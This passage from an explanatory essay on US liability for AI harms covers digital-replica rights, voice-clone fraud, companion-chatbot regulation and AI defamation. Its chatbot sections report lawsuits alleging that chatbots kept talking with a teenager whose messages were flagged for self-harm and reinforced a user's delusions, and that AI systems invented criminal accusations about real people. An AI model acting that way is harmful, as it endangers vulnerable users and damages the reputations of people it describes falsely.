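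The 2026 version deals with part of this. An adult must now sign her own licence, unless a union agreement that addresses digital replicas governs it. But the licence doesn't have to describe the uses any more precisely than before, and a company can keep using replicas made under a licence after it expires. A representative can still sign for a child, but a court must approve the licence, which ends when the child turns eighteen.

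Rothman also objects that the bill does not address deception itself. A licensed clone could mislead millions of listeners, and nobody would have a claim under the bill, because only the holder of the right can sue. A criminal law or a consumer-protection agency could address that harm directly. The bill would also let heirs control a dead person's voice for up to 70 years, and Rothman fears that estate taxes on the new right could force families to commercialise their dead relatives.

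Performers reply that without a federal right they have too little bargaining power. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, chief negotiator of SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, said in testimony published by the union that members see unregulated AI as an "existential threat" to their ability to insist on consent and fair pay. More than 16,000 members signed a letter urging Congress to pass the bill, according to No Film School's *16,000+ Actors Sign SAG-AFTRA Letter Demanding Congress Pass the NO FAKES Act*. In written answers to senators, Crabtree-Ireland (2024) denied that the bill favoured union members, saying that anyone who works under a union contract gets its protections. Rothman points out that this leaves out people whose employers have no union contract.

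The two sides disagree about who should hold the power to sue, and both have a good case. Performers need a right they can enforce, and Rothman's proposal to require specific consent from the person depicted would make that right more useful to them. Few people in the dispute are asking for more prosecutions.

### Fraud by cloned voice

A woman answers the phone and hears what sounds like her grandson, sobbing that he has crashed a car and needs $9,000 for bail. The voice is a clone made from a video he posted online. The caller has committed wire fraud, a federal crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

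The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of about $893 million. That is roughly $40,000 a complaint, and about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in losses it recorded for all internet crime. These AI totals include fake investment videos and other schemes besides voice cloning. They could also be too low or too high, because many victims never report a fraud, and those who do may not know whether the voice was artificial.

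In early 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and other colleagues. The employee sent the fraudsters about $25 million in 15 transfers.

A new right to sue the caller would add almost nothing. Fraud victims can already sue for their losses, and a federal law on unwanted calls allows fixed damages of $500 a call, or up to $1,500 for a wilful violation. The Federal Communications Commission confirmed in February 2024 that this law covers AI-generated voices, a month after calls imitating President Biden's voice reached voters in New Hampshire. But the grandmother has only a false phone number and perhaps the address of a cryptocurrency wallet, so she has almost no chance of collecting an award of any size.

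Prosecutors have a better chance. In March 2025 federal prosecutors in Vermont charged 25 Canadians over a scheme in which callers posing as relatives in trouble allegedly took more than $21 million from elderly Americans in over 40 states. Canadian police arrested most of the defendants. But investigators needed years to build the case, and prosecutors can seldom return all the money.

Private suits might be more useful against the companies whose services fraudsters use. Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful safeguard against copying someone's voice without permission. In some cases a customer only had to tick a box confirming he had the right to clone the voice. A victim could argue that such a company was negligent, but she would first have to find out which product the fraudster used.

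The NO FAKES Act would not help the grandmother much, although its sponsors promote it as a measure against fraud. In a press release from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), sponsors said that AI should not give scammers "a free pass" to exploit someone's voice. But the grandmother lost the money, and the right belongs to the grandson whose voice was copied. A single phone call probably does not make the clone available "to the public". The bill also protects companies that sell general cloning tools, unless they design or market the tools to copy specifically identified people without permission.

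Banks are a better source of compensation. American law generally requires a bank to refund a transfer made by a thief, but not one that a customer was tricked into making. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers tricked in this way, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. A British grandmother in the same position would not have to find the caller or hire a lawyer, and both banks have a reason to stop suspicious payments.

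Fraud is therefore the clearest case for criminal law, because hardly any lawful speech resembles it. Parodists, for example, do not use a copied voice to trick people into sending money.

### Chatbots and their users

By contrast, parents who believe a chatbot harmed their child know which company runs it. That company may be worth billions, and its servers probably hold the whole conversation.

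California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which are designed to meet users' social needs. Companies that operate them must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also publish and follow a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors.

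A person injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an order to comply, legal fees, and either actual losses or $1,000 a violation, whichever is greater. The fixed sum matters little to a family whose child has died, because its losses are far larger, but it matters more in weaker cases. A company that failed to give the required reminders to 100,000 minors might appear to owe $100 million, but each plaintiff would have to show that the failure had injured them. Illinois's biometric law does not require proof of injury, so SB 243 should produce fewer claims from people who suffered no harm.

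Families had begun suing before SB 243 existed, using ordinary claims such as negligence and defective design. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to rule at that early stage that the words were speech, and let most of the claims continue. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in other states, on terms they did not disclose.

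Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. Causation is the hardest part of these cases, since a suicidal teenager usually has other troubles that a company can blame. But the suits seem to have had some effect before they ended. In late 2025 Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots, though regulators and legislators were also pressing the company by then.

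OpenAI has faced similar claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, allege that its systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In another suit, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about her. She was not a user, so her estate might find it harder to show that OpenAI owed her a duty.

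Rothman notes that California's AB 316 stops defendants from escaping civil liability by arguing that an AI tool acted "autonomously". The families still have to prove causation and either fault or a defect.

States can also sue. In January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI, accusing it of endangering children. A state that shows the company misled parents about safety does not have to prove what caused a particular death.

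### Should any of this be a crime?

In October 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban companion chatbots for minors. It would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it encourages suicide or solicits minors for sexual conduct. The maximum fine of $100,000 might deter a small start-up, but it would be less than a large AI company's legal bill for one lawsuit.

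A Tennessee bill, SB 1493, went much further. As introduced, it would have made it a felony to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide, provide emotional support through open-ended conversation, or develop an emotional relationship with a user. The offence would have been in the same class as second-degree murder, with a minimum sentence of 15 years in prison. Neither SB 1493 nor the GUARD Act appears to have become law.

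The Tennessee bill puts a lot of lawful speech at risk. Some lonely adults value a sympathetic chatbot, and a developer facing 15 years in prison would probably remove anything resembling comfort. A narrower criminal law is easier to defend, but prosecutors would have to prove what people at the company knew. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over ChatGPT's exchanges with the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University. It is very hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt that an executive knew how a chatbot would respond to one of hundreds of millions of users.

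The case for criminal liability is stronger if managers hide clear warnings that a product is endangering children. Otherwise, criminal law has fewer advantages here than against the makers of fake nudes, because the company is easy to find and can pay, and a plaintiff's lawyer can demand its internal documents.

Congress is also considering the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Whether victims could sue under it would depend on the final wording. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), federal courts have refused to infer a private right of action unless Congress intended to create one. Wording that made developers liable "to" the injured person would be good evidence of that intention. If only a regulator could enforce the rule,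 victims would probably have to rely on state law. The rule might help the Adams estate, but it is unclear whether it would help the Garcia family, because Setzer was a user rather than a third party.

### False statements about real people

A chatbot can also harm people who have never used it by producing false claims about them. In 2023 a journalist using ChatGPT got an answer that falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist checked the claim and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025. The judge found that OpenAI's warnings about errors would have stopped a reasonable reader from taking the answer as fact, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had suffered no loss.

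A company whose customers believe a false answer has a better claim. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google after its AI-generated search summaries allegedly stated that the state attorney general was suing Wolf River. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result.

Criminal law has almost no role when a chatbot invents an accusation. Some states still have criminal libel laws, but prosecutors rarely use them, and the Supreme Court held in *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964) that a conviction for criticising officials requires knowledge that the statement was false or reckless disregard for the truth. Usually nobody at the company knows the chatbot has made the accusation. Heavy civil liability also has a drawback, because a provider could avoid it by refusing to answer any question about a living person, including questions the chatbot could answer accurately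 about politicians and convicted fraudsters.

The table compares these harms with intimate deepfakes.

| Harm | Can the victim find the wrongdoer? | Can the defendant pay? | Does it fall on one identifiable person? | How much lawful speech lies nearby? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate deepfake | Often at a school; much harder on an anonymous forum | Rarely, unless the defendant is a company | Yes | Little |
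| Copied voice or likeness | Usually, if the use is commercial | Businesses can; individuals often cannot | Yes, though a company may control the right to sue | A lot, including parody, news and biography |
| Fraud by cloned voice or video | Seldom; many fraudsters are abroad | Seldom; the money has usually gone | The person deceived loses the money, and someone else loses control of a voice | Almost none |
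| Chatbot harm to users | Yes | Yes, for the large providers | Usually the user, but the cause is disputed | A great deal |
| False statements by AI | Yes, if the victim learns of the statement | Yes, for the large providers | Yes | A great deal |
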